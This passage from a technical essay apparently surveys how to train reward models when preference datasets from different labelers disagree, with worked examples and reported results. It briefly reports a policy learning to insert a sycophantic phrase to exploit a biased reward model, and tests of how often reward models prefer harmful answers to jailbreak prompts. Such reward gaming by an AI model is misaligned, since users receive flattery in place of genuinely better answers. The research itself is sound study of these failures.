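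This brings the data much closer to what invariant causal prediction requires, because nobody intervenes on the label. It also eases the shortage of environments, since dozens of response-model pairs might be enough for IRM if the spurious correlations differ among them.

Researchers can also create that variation, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* did for text classification, but selecting pairs by which response won can create concept shift, which the restriction was meant to avoid. Suppose the longer response in a certain kind of pair wins 60% of the time. If we keep every pair where it won and only half of those where it lost, its win rate rises to 75%. Selecting by the text alone, such as by length and an independent accuracy check, avoids this problem.

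Splitting by topic can also change who the labelers are. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that when users both write the prompts and choose the preferred responses, their objectives affect both. In Chatbot Arena, for example, people who ask about programming may want different things from those who ask for stories. SHP's forums have the same problem because each has its own voters and moderators. Splitting by response model is safer because Arena's visitors don't choose which models answer them.

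The main drawback of restricting the environments to one judge is that the judge's biases cannot be detected. If GPT-4 rates numbered lists higher regardless of who wrote them, IRM will keep that preference because it is constant across all of UltraFeedback's environments. Labels from a second source could have exposed it. The restriction therefore helps identify what one judge consistently rewards, but not whether anyone else would want it.

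### Partial invariance

A compromise is to require invariance only among sources that resemble each other. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two causes. The first always has an effect of +1, while the second has an effect of +1 in some environments and −1 in others. A third variable is a noisy copy of the outcome, so it is spurious. IRM across all environments keeps only the first cause. If we group the environments by the sign of the second cause's effect, IRM within each group can keep both causes and still drop the copy.

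Informality might act as the second cause. The signs that Movva and colleagues found for it suggest two groups, one containing Reddit and Arena and the other containing HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. But splitting the datasets into groups of two and three worsens the shortage of environments. With only HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, each group could easily shrink to one dataset.

We also have to know how to form the groups and which one matches the intended use. With 20 datasets, each dataset belongs to 524,288 possible groups. Choraria and colleagues note that without outside information, the computation needed to search for the right group grows exponentially with the number of environments. They use information such as dates to judge which environments are close. For preference datasets, records of who judged the responses and what question they answered could serve the same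 purpose.

The method has two versions. One trains only on the chosen group. The other trains on all the data but applies the invariance constraint only within the group, which wastes less data. In one experiment, linear models learned to predict house prices from houses built between 1910 and 1970 and were tested on newer ones:

| Training method | Houses used for training | Average error | Error on worst test group |
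|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Pooled | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM within the group | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| All data, constraint within the group | 1910–1970 | 0.490 | 1.035 |

Partial invariance clearly beats IRM here, but its average result is nearly the same as that of pooled training on the same newer houses (0.427 against 0.431). The constraint's advantage over pooled training is mainly on the worst test group. In labeling terms in scientific papers, the best partial-invariance model was 80.7% accurate and pooled training on the same years was 80.4% accurate, too small a difference to matter. The image results were more encouraging, with average accuracies of about 74% for partial invariance and 69% for pooled training on similarly chosen data, though they varied a lot between runs.

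*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* acknowledges that pooled training would probably beat both IRM and partial invariance in its simplest setting, where the true causes are already known. The argument for partial invariance depends on the data having spurious features to remove. For preference data, a sensible first baseline is therefore pooled training on the group of similar datasets, and the invariance constraint isn't worth adding unless it improves on that baseline.

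### Invariance to a named feature

When the concern is a specific feature, such as length, datasets don't need to agree about anything else. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, by Wang and colleagues, aims for counterfactual invariance, meaning that a response's score would stay the same if only the unwanted feature changed. Because this requirement is on the score rather than the label probabilities, it can hold even when label sources have different preferences.

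It is hard to know how a 100-word answer would have read at 50 words with everything else unchanged. Wang and colleagues' penalty, described earlier, therefore requires only the same distribution of scores at every length, which is easier to check. A second version of their method applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. After RLHF with an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 63%, and the second version to 20%. On movie reviews where one topic was linked to positive labels, the second version reduced the bias but also lowered accuracy, from 76% to 56% for reviews that mention comedy.

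The method assumes that the label combines a true reward with a direct effect of the unwanted feature, and that this effect is a bias. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" refers to what the user believes to be true. The labels can't confirm this belief. If raters choose longer answers because they want more detail, the method will remove something they value.

Requiring equal score distributions can also penalize a correct reward model. In the first dataset of the earlier accuracy example, the more accurate response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that scored only accuracy would give longer responses higher scores on average there, so the penalty would push it away from scoring correctly. Applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the more accurate response still makes up 97%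 of the longer chosen responses and 69% of the shorter ones. Comparing padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would test the intended property more directly.

Removing spurious features doesn't make up for a change of labeler either. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* trained reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on other datasets. Its method raised accuracy from 57.8% to 60.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 58.5% to 66.2% on TruthfulQA. On SHP, which is labeled by Reddit votes, accuracy was 54.2% with ordinary training and 53.9% with the new method. SHP's text also differs from HH-RLHF's, so the labelers may not be the only reason the method didn't help there, but one would expect this result if Reddit voters and paid workers want different things.

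### DIAL: different text, same labels

Wu and Choudhury's domain-invariant reward model, DIAL, is a favorable case because it mostly keeps the label source fixed while the text changes. (The 2026 paper *DIAL*, on order effects in model judges, is unrelated.) A critic learns to tell the labeled source domain from the unlabeled target domain, while the underlying language model learns to make them indistinguishable. Another part of the model learns the preferences from the source labels.

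Their theory explains why this should work:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

Here ε is the reward model's error in the source or target domain, W₁ is the distance between the two distributions, and K limits how quickly the reward can change as the text changes. If the source error and the distance are both small, the target error must be small too.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in four settings. The first three rows below show average accuracy, and the last shows rank correlation with human scores:

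| Source → target | What the labels have in common | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English SHP → Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | The same Reddit votes | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| SHP rewritten in formal language → original SHP | Reddit votes from the same forums | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| 10 labeled safety examples → the full safety dataset | The same dataset and labels | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
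| Fragments of student essays → full essays | Human scores, collected separately | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL closes the whole gap to a target-trained model for the translations and about half of it in the next two settings. It closes only 14% of the gap for the essays, the only setting where the target labels came from a separate scoring exercise. A simpler method, which also trained the model to generate the preferred source responses, did slightly better on the essays, at 0.562. The essays were much longer than the fragments, and Wu and Choudhury attribute the weak result to the difference in complexity. Their experiment can't show how much the separate scoring contributed.

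There is little reason to expect the other gains to hold when the labelers change. DIAL trains without target labels, so it would learn the same rewards whether the target labelers were Reddit voters, paid workers or GPT-4. Suppose the source and target texts are identical and the model matches the source labelers perfectly. If the target labelers disagree with the source labelers on 30% of pairs, the model will be wrong on all of those pairs. With zero distance between the domains, the bound would give a target error of zero, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes one true reward function for both domains.

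If the new labelers were only noisier, DIAL's ranking would still be right, even though its measured accuracy would fall. A test could have paid workers relabel the translated SHP pairs, then compare DIAL's accuracy on each set of labels with that of a model trained on that set. Because the text would stay the same, any extra drop in accuracy on the new labels would come from the change of labeler.

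Wu and Choudhury also warn that the model can match the two domains incorrectly. If the source task is to pick the vegetable from a group of fruits, and the target task is to pick the fruit from a group of vegetables, the model could align fruits with vegetables but still learn the reward "not fruit". More varied target data may help, but the critic alone can't identify the right alignment.

### Whether a coarse common core is enough

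Defenders of invariance across datasets can reply that every alternative also requires something to stay constant. Source-specific scales need a common ordering, and restricted environments need a judge who applies the same standards throughout. Even training on a single dataset requires assuming that its labels are informative about what future users will want. If some constancy is unavoidable, perhaps it is enough for label sources to agree on large differences in quality, such as whether an answer is correct and on topic.

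This is a good reply, but a small example shows its limits. Suppose two sources both give accuracy a weight of 2, but one gives informality a weight of +0.5 and the other −0.5. If A is one unit more accurate than B, both sources favor A even if the two responses differ by a full unit of informality. If A is only 0.2 units more accurate and one unit more informal, A's score minus B's is +0.9 in the first source and −0.1 in the second, so the sources disagree. They agree wherever the preferences they share outweigh the ones they disagree about.

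The transfer results from StackExchange to Arena suggest that such a core exists for at least some datasets. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) adds a reason to care most about this core. Errors from a judge's inconsistency on nearly equal responses tend to average out, while mistakes about very unequal ones do more damage to the final ranking. But this argument covers only random inconsistency. If one group always prefers the informal answer in close pairs, more data won't average out that preference.

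The reply therefore succeeds when the sources agree on the pairs that matter for the intended use and the training method can use that agreement. Filtering out wrong or irrelevant answers is a good example. Improving an already strong language model is harder, because most of its answers are correct and the remaining choices are close. The method must also require a common ordering rather than identical probabilities, since exact IRM under log loss can discard features that the sources agree on. Finally, the developer has to want the shared preference, which may not be the case for a preference about length.

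The narrower requirement fails for requests for violent or illegal help if one source strongly prefers a refusal and another strongly prefers compliance. That difference is large, and no common ordering exists for those pairs. To find such cases, we can take the pairs on which one source is nearly unanimous and have the other sources label them. If they almost always choose the same response, the sources share an ordering for that kind of pair. If they are nearly unanimous for the other response, someone has to decide which source to follow.

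## Training a reward model that knows where its labels came from

Most teams merge preference datasets and fit one reward model even when the label sources disagree about the same pairs. The model then resolves each disagreement, usually by a rule that nobody chose. Source-aware training gives the model the source of each label so it can learn each source's preferences. How much this helps depends on how strongly the sources disagree and whether they judged similar text.

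### How pooled training resolves disagreements

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. In pooled training, the label source is hidden context, and so is the question that the labeler answered. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. For a set of responses $\mathcal{A}$, the Borda count of response A is its average probability of winning:

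$$\mathrm{BC}(A)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{B\in\mathcal{A}}\Pr(A\succ B)$$

The probabilities are those in the merged data, so each source counts in proportion to its number of labels. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of responses.

A made-up example shows how much the mix can matter. Three responses answer the same prompt. From best to worst, paid raters always rank them A, B, C, while forum voters always rank them B, C, A.

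| | 60% of labels from raters | 75% of labels from raters |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 75% |
| A beats C | 60% | 75% |
| B beats C | 100% | 100% |
| Average win rate of A | 60% | 75% |
| Average win rate of B | **70%** | 62.5% |
| Average win rate of C | 20% | 12.5% |

With 60% of the labels from raters, the pooled model scores B highest, even though A wins most comparisons with B and most with C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other option head-to-head. If everyone's preferences stay the same but the raters' share rises above two thirds, A overtakes B, and at 75% A scores highest.

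C also affects the result, although neither group likes it best. B's average win rate is higher because B always beats C. If the dataset had no comparisons with C, A would come first whenever raters supplied more than half of the labels. The raters could also put A first by falsely ranking B last. In the 60% mix, this would lower B's average win rate to 40%, and A would lead with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

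People usually don't choose the mix of label sources deliberately. If someone merges the full versions of SHP, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Reddit voters account for 43% of the labels, GPT-4 for 38% and Anthropic's workers for 18%, because of how many pairs each team published.

Pooling does better when the hidden context is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden context shifts the value of every response by independent random amounts with the same well-behaved distribution, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. In general, though, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer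 not to read about grants for low-income students, while the few who need the grants would benefit enormously.

The theorem only loosely describes downloaded datasets, because their comparisons aren't spread evenly. A large pooled model can also recognize each source by its style and apply that source's standard. This works well on familiar text, but the model may apply the wrong standard to anything new.

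Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case like this on HH-RLHF, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models a set of jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and counted how often the model scored the harmful response above the safe one:

| Trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
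| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Bai and colleagues had found that models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds of ordinary test pair. Many jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless, so this finding is consistent with the 25.1% if the pooled model relies on the prompt to determine which standard applies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each response, instead of a single score, when nobody recorded where the labels came from. The range is wide where the training labels conflict. In one version of the method, ranking responses by the low end of the range cut how often the reward model preferred harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness pairs stayed at 66.2%.

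The same method gives an easy warning sign by estimating how much of the variation in scores the text explains. In another version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A drop like that after a merge suggests that the sources' labels reflect different preferences, though adding a noisier dataset could also lower the number.

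### How much accuracy a source label can add

Zhu and colleagues put a lower bound on what pooling costs. They compare the best possible predictor that sees only the input with the best possible one that also sees some information about the source. Their bound uses two quantities:

- The margin γ is the smallest gap, over all pairs and sources, between the probabilities of the most likely label and the next most likely one. If every source picks its favorite at least 70% of the time, γ is 0.4.
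- The disagreement rate ε is the chance that two sources, drawn at random for the same pair, favor different responses.

The bound is then:

$$\text{error}_{\text{pooled}}-\text{error}_{\text{informed}}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, knowing the source reduces the error rate by at least 2 percentage points.

On a disputed pair, the pooled model must pick one response, so it loses at least γ in accuracy on labels from every source that favors the other. The division by 2 allows for the worst case, in which one of the disagreeing sources is very rare.

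The actual loss can be twice as large. Suppose two equally common sources disagree on 20% of pairs. Two random draws come from different sources half the time, so ε is 0.1. If each source picks its preferred response exactly 70% of the time, the informed model is right 70% of the time. The pooled model is right 70% of the time on undisputed pairs and 50% on disputed ones, so its overall accuracy is 66%, a loss of 4 points.

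Many pairs in real preference data are nearly coin flips, so the data has no useful minimum margin. A more general result by Zhu and colleagues doesn't need one. It shows that the loss is at least the average margin over all the labels, counting zero wherever the pooled and informed predictors pick the same response. When there are only two possible labels, the loss equals this average, because the pooled predictor's pick is less probable than the other label by exactly the margin.

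This lets developers estimate the benefit of source labels before training. Suppose a relabeling test shows that two equally common sources favor different responses on 20% of pairs, but that on those pairs each source favors its pick by only 52% to 48%, a margin of 0.04. The source label can then add at most 0.4 points of accuracy. If each source instead favors its pick by 80% to 20%, the label can add up to 6 points.

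### Why two experiments found such different gains

Zhu and colleagues tested source-aware training on two collections of text where people label differently. The first contains sentences whose sentiment annotators rated on a five-point scale. Four or five people rated each sentence, and they disagreed about 40% of the time. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IRM | 48.1% |
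| Pooled training | 49.1% |
| Told the annotator's demographic profile | 90.5% |

IRM did no better than pooled training, as one would expect under concept shift. But it is hard to believe that demographics explain the 41-point gain from a demographic profile.

The profile described in the appendix has 12 fields, including age, race, income, education, politics, and where the person grew up and lives now, which together could nearly identify an individual. The appendix also reports an experiment in which the researchers froze the language model and trained small classifiers on top of it. Adding the profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy by less than 1 point, but it raised a small neural network's accuracy by 23 points in one setup and 30 in the other.

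A linear classifier can use the profile only to shift the predicted ratings in the same way for every sentence. So there is little sign that some groups give higher ratings overall than others. The gain must come from combining the profile fields with each other or with the sentence. A network that had learned to recognize individual people would show this pattern.

Zhu and colleagues don't explain the gain or say whether the people in the test set also appear in the training set. If they do, the model may have learned the habits of particular annotators. Even then, 90.5% would seem surprisingly high. An earlier method that learns a representation of each annotator reached 64.6% with the same language model, and the chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. Rerunning the experiment with only new annotators in the test set would show how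 much of the gain remains.

The second experiment did use new people, as none of the 1,334 Amazon reviewers in the test set appeared in training. The model predicted each review's star rating. Instead of a profile, it saw 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% with pooled training to 73.4%, and from 55.1% to 56.4% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy. The pooled result varied by about 1.1 points between runs, so the average gain is barely larger than the noise.

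For preference datasets, the Amazon result is probably the better guide to how much a source description can help when the model has never seen the labeler. The gain should be larger for a known source with thousands of labels, such as GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, because the model can learn that source's preferences directly.

A gain from the source label doesn't prove concept shift, either. In a third experiment, Zhu and colleagues classified images in different styles, such as photographs and sketches, where the style doesn't change the correct label. Telling a small model the style raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4%. A larger model from the same family reached 98.6% with or without the style label. A weak model can use the source label as a shortcut to something it could have worked out from the input. A developer who sees a gain should check whether it persists in a larger model.

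### When the prompt gives the source away

A source-aware model should also be able to predict, for example, how a Reddit voter would judge a chatbot's reply. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* tests whether this works on HH-RLHF. In that dataset, the labeler's objective is confounded with the type of prompt because the helpfulness and red-teaming workers wrote different kinds of prompts. The original data therefore contains no harmlessness judgments of ordinary requests.

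The study fills this gap with synthetic labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues created, which judge each pair by the other objective. It then builds six training sets of 30,000 pairs that differ in how often the prompt type matches the objective. A 100% match reproduces the original data, and at 50% the two are unrelated. Each of three reward models receives the objective along with the text:

- The base model takes the objective as one more input next to the text.
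- The multihead model converts the text into a shared set of features, then uses a separate output network for each objective.
- The adversarial model is the multihead model plus a critic like Wu and Choudhury's, which here pushes the shared features to hide the objective.

These are the accuracies on mismatched test pairs, such as ordinary requests that someone judges for harmlessness:

| Training pairs whose prompt type matches the objective | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
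|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With a 100% match, all three models score close to chance on mismatched pairs and 64–68% on matched ones. The more elaborate designs don't help, because the training data contains no information about how someone judging harmlessness would compare answers to an ordinary request.

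Replacing 3,000 of the 30,000 training pairs with mismatched ones, which lowers the match from 100% to 90%, raises the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs by 5.4 points. That is more than half of the 10.2 points it gains when the match is lowered to 50%. Its accuracy on matched pairs stays at 68.4%. The labels are synthetic and the models use a frozen language model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to human labelers. But the pattern suggests that the first few thousand labels on another source's text help much more than the next few thousand.

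HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback together resemble the 100% case, since each source judged its own kind of text. A source-aware model trained on their original labels can predict Reddit votes on Reddit comments, but its predictions of Reddit votes on chatbot replies are guesswork. A few thousand new GPT-4 labels on pairs from HH-RLHF and SHP would cheaply supply some of the missing data, but not the Reddit votes on chatbot replies.

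If the model only adds a fixed number to the score for each source, that number cancels out of every comparison, so the result is pooled training with extra parameters that do nothing. The source has to change how the model weights features of the response, and separate output networks are a simple way to ensure this.

Source labels can't make up for a lack of variety within a single source. In a second experiment, the same study computed labels from UltraFeedback's ratings, with fixed weights of 1/4 for truthfulness and 3/4 for instruction-following. It varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training pairs, then tested on pairs where they favored different responses. Accuracy was 64.5% when the ratings were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so even GPT-4's own labels may not be enough for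 a reward model to learn which of the two affects GPT-4's judgments more.

### Letting a small trusted set weight the labels

Source-aware training needs to know where each label came from. Driss and colleagues instead give each training example its own weight and let a small set of trusted comparisons, the target set, determine the weights:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(w)\big),\qquad \theta(w)\ \text{trained on}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

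Here ℓᵢ is the usual logistic loss on example i, and θ(w) is the reward model that results from training with weights w. Every weight starts at 1. The method trains the model for a while, measures its loss on the target set, and calculates how a slightly larger weight on each example would have changed that loss. It raises the weights of examples that would reduce the loss, lowers those of examples that would increase it, and then continues training. Solving the problem exactly would take too much computation, so most of the paper's experiments update the weights about ten times per training run.

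In one experiment, the training data was 155,577 Chatbot Arena votes, and the target set was 6,796 comparisons in science, math and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers. Log loss on separate test pairs of the same kind as the target set was 0.6631 with equal weights and 0.5572 with learned weights. Guessing 50% for every pair gives 0.693, so the model learned very little about these judgments from equally weighted Arena votes. Log loss also depends on the size of the score gaps, so part of the improvement may come from better scaling of the scores rather than better ordering of the responses.

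Driss and colleagues also combined 45,000 Arena votes with 110,000 synthetic labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which agrees with Arena's visitors about 68% of the time. The target was a set of Arena votes on expert-level prompts. The mixture did worse than the human votes alone when the weights were equal, but better than either source alone when the weights were learned.

Because weights can't be negative, the method can ignore a bad label but not reverse it, whereas Movva and colleagues got their safety improvement by flipping labels. The method can also overfit. When Driss and colleagues learned a separate weight for each of the 155,577 votes from 3,000 expert comparisons, the first few updates lowered the test loss and later ones raised it. A version that calculates weights from the text with 4,609 parameters did about as well as separate weights in their science and coding experiments, and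 it can also weight examples that weren't in the original training set.

Simpler methods that keep only the most useful-looking examples can produce a very poor reward model. One such method kept a tenth of the Arena pairs. The shorter response won in 80.6% of the pairs it kept, compared with 40.3% of all the pairs. The model trained on them had a test loss of 1.739, far worse than guessing. Driss and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to rely on length.

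In these tests, the best use of a small, fixed number of trusted comparisons was to train on most of them and keep 250 for setting the weights. This beat training on all of them at every set size tested.

### Relabeling to one standard

Another option is to replace labels that conflict. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, cleaned them up in two stages, and trained reward models on 26 million of them.

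The first stage covered about 1 million pairs. For each pair, language models described the type of task, how controversial it was, and what users would want from an answer, and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators checked these descriptions and guidelines and labeled a portion of the pairs under a common protocol. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. Other language models labeled the rest after seeing similar pairs with the human labels. The team repeated this eight times, each time looking for more pairs like the ones its reward model got wrong.

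This is one procedure with many guidelines, which seems sensible because a good joke and a good proof have little in common. It removes the differences between the original sources, but the guidelines for different pairs may still be inconsistent with each other.

The second stage involved no human labeling. When the reward model from the first stage predicted a pair's existing label with high confidence, Liu and colleagues kept that label without checking it again. Many of the 26 million labels therefore still come from their original sources. As with any such filter, agreement between the datasets afterward does not show whether their labelers agreed.

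Their 8-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model they tested, a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain probably comes from the amount of data and the newer base model, although their experiments indicate that label quality also contributed.

Relabeling is probably the simplest solution for a team that knows what standard it wants. But it discards what the original labelers knew that wasn't in the text, such as whether a recipe worked.

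### Describing a source with examples

A fixed list of sources doesn't help with a labeler who isn't on it. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that takes up to 16 example comparisons as input before it scores a new pair. The examples show what the current judge prefers, so the same model can serve different judges without retraining. Accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples.

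The model gives each response two numbers, a score and a measure of confidence. The difference between the scores determines the predicted preference, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the confidence determines how tightly the model's estimate clusters around that prediction. A penalty keeps the estimate close to "anything is possible" when there are few examples, and it weakens as the number of examples, N, grows. With the penalty's basic strength set to 1, the loss on a training pair is lowest when the chosen response gets a probability of:

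$$\mu^*=\frac{N+1}{N+2}$$

That is 67% with one example and 94% with 16. Some of the extra confidence is therefore built into the training and isn't evidence that the examples were informative.

The choice of examples matters as much as their number. If all 16 contrast a correct answer with a wrong one, they can't show whether the judge likes jokes. If they all come from cooking questions, the model must extrapolate to what the same judge would want from legal advice, which is the confounding problem again. Including pairs in which features conflict helps, as it does in a relabeling test.

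### Whose judgment the score should predict

All of these methods require someone to make a choice that is left implicit in pooled training. For a source-aware model, someone must choose which source it imitates when scoring a new response. Learned weights require a target set, relabeling requires a protocol, and a model that reads examples requires someone to pick them. Different choices can produce different reward models from the same training data. For example, one of Driss and colleagues' two target sets represents Arena visitors with difficult questions, while the other mostly represents specialists and checked answers.

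Training a reward model on pooled data also involves a choice about whose preferences to predict. At best, the model predicts the likely verdict of a labeler drawn at random from the merged data. This is a good target if the language model's users resemble that mixture. But in a merge of SHP, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, 43% of the labels come from Reddit voters and 38% from GPT-4, which doesn't resemble any language model's users.

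A developer who wants to serve several groups can average the scores that a source-aware model predicts for each one. This at least makes the weights explicit, but the scores must first be put on a common scale. Suppose response A leads response B by 1 point for one source and trails by 3 points for another, so the average favors B. If the second source's gaps are large only because hundreds of votes went into each label, its gap on the first source's scale might be −0.5, and the average would then favor A. Source-specific scales can correct for how decisive the labels are, but the developer can't tell from comparisons which group cares more about the outcome.

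Averaging across sources makes no sense for some prompts. If one source's labels favor refusing a request for help with a crime and another's favor complying, a response halfway between the two could be worse than either. The developer has to choose one source for that type of prompt, but can choose differently for other types. For example, it is reasonable to follow Arena's visitors on formatting and HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels on violent requests.

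### From test result to training target

The table assumes that the developer has compared the sources, ideally on shared pairs.

| What the tests show | What to train |
|---|---|
| The sources have the same label probabilities | Pooled training. Try an invariance penalty only if a spurious feature varies between the datasets. |
| They favor the same responses, but some are more decisive | Pooled training if only the winner of each pair matters, or one scale per source if the sizes of the score gaps matter too |
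| They disagree only on close calls | Pooled training, since a source label would add little accuracy |
| They disagree clearly, but future users resemble the merged mix of labelers | Pooled training, with the mix set on purpose |
| They disagree clearly, and one source matches the intended use | A model of that source's labels. Add other data only if it improves accuracy on that source's held-out pairs. |
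| They disagree clearly, several of them matter, and they judged similar text | Source-aware training with a separate output for each source |
| They disagree clearly, and each judged a different kind of text | Nothing yet. First have each source label some of the others' pairs, or relabel everything to one standard. |
| The sources are unknown or very mixed, but a small trusted set exists | Pooled data with learned weights, keeping some trusted pairs for testing |
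| New users have their own tastes and can supply a few comparisons each | A reward model that reads example comparisons |
| The sources are nearly unanimous in opposite directions on one type of prompt | Labels from one chosen source for that type of prompt, after removing or relabeling the others |
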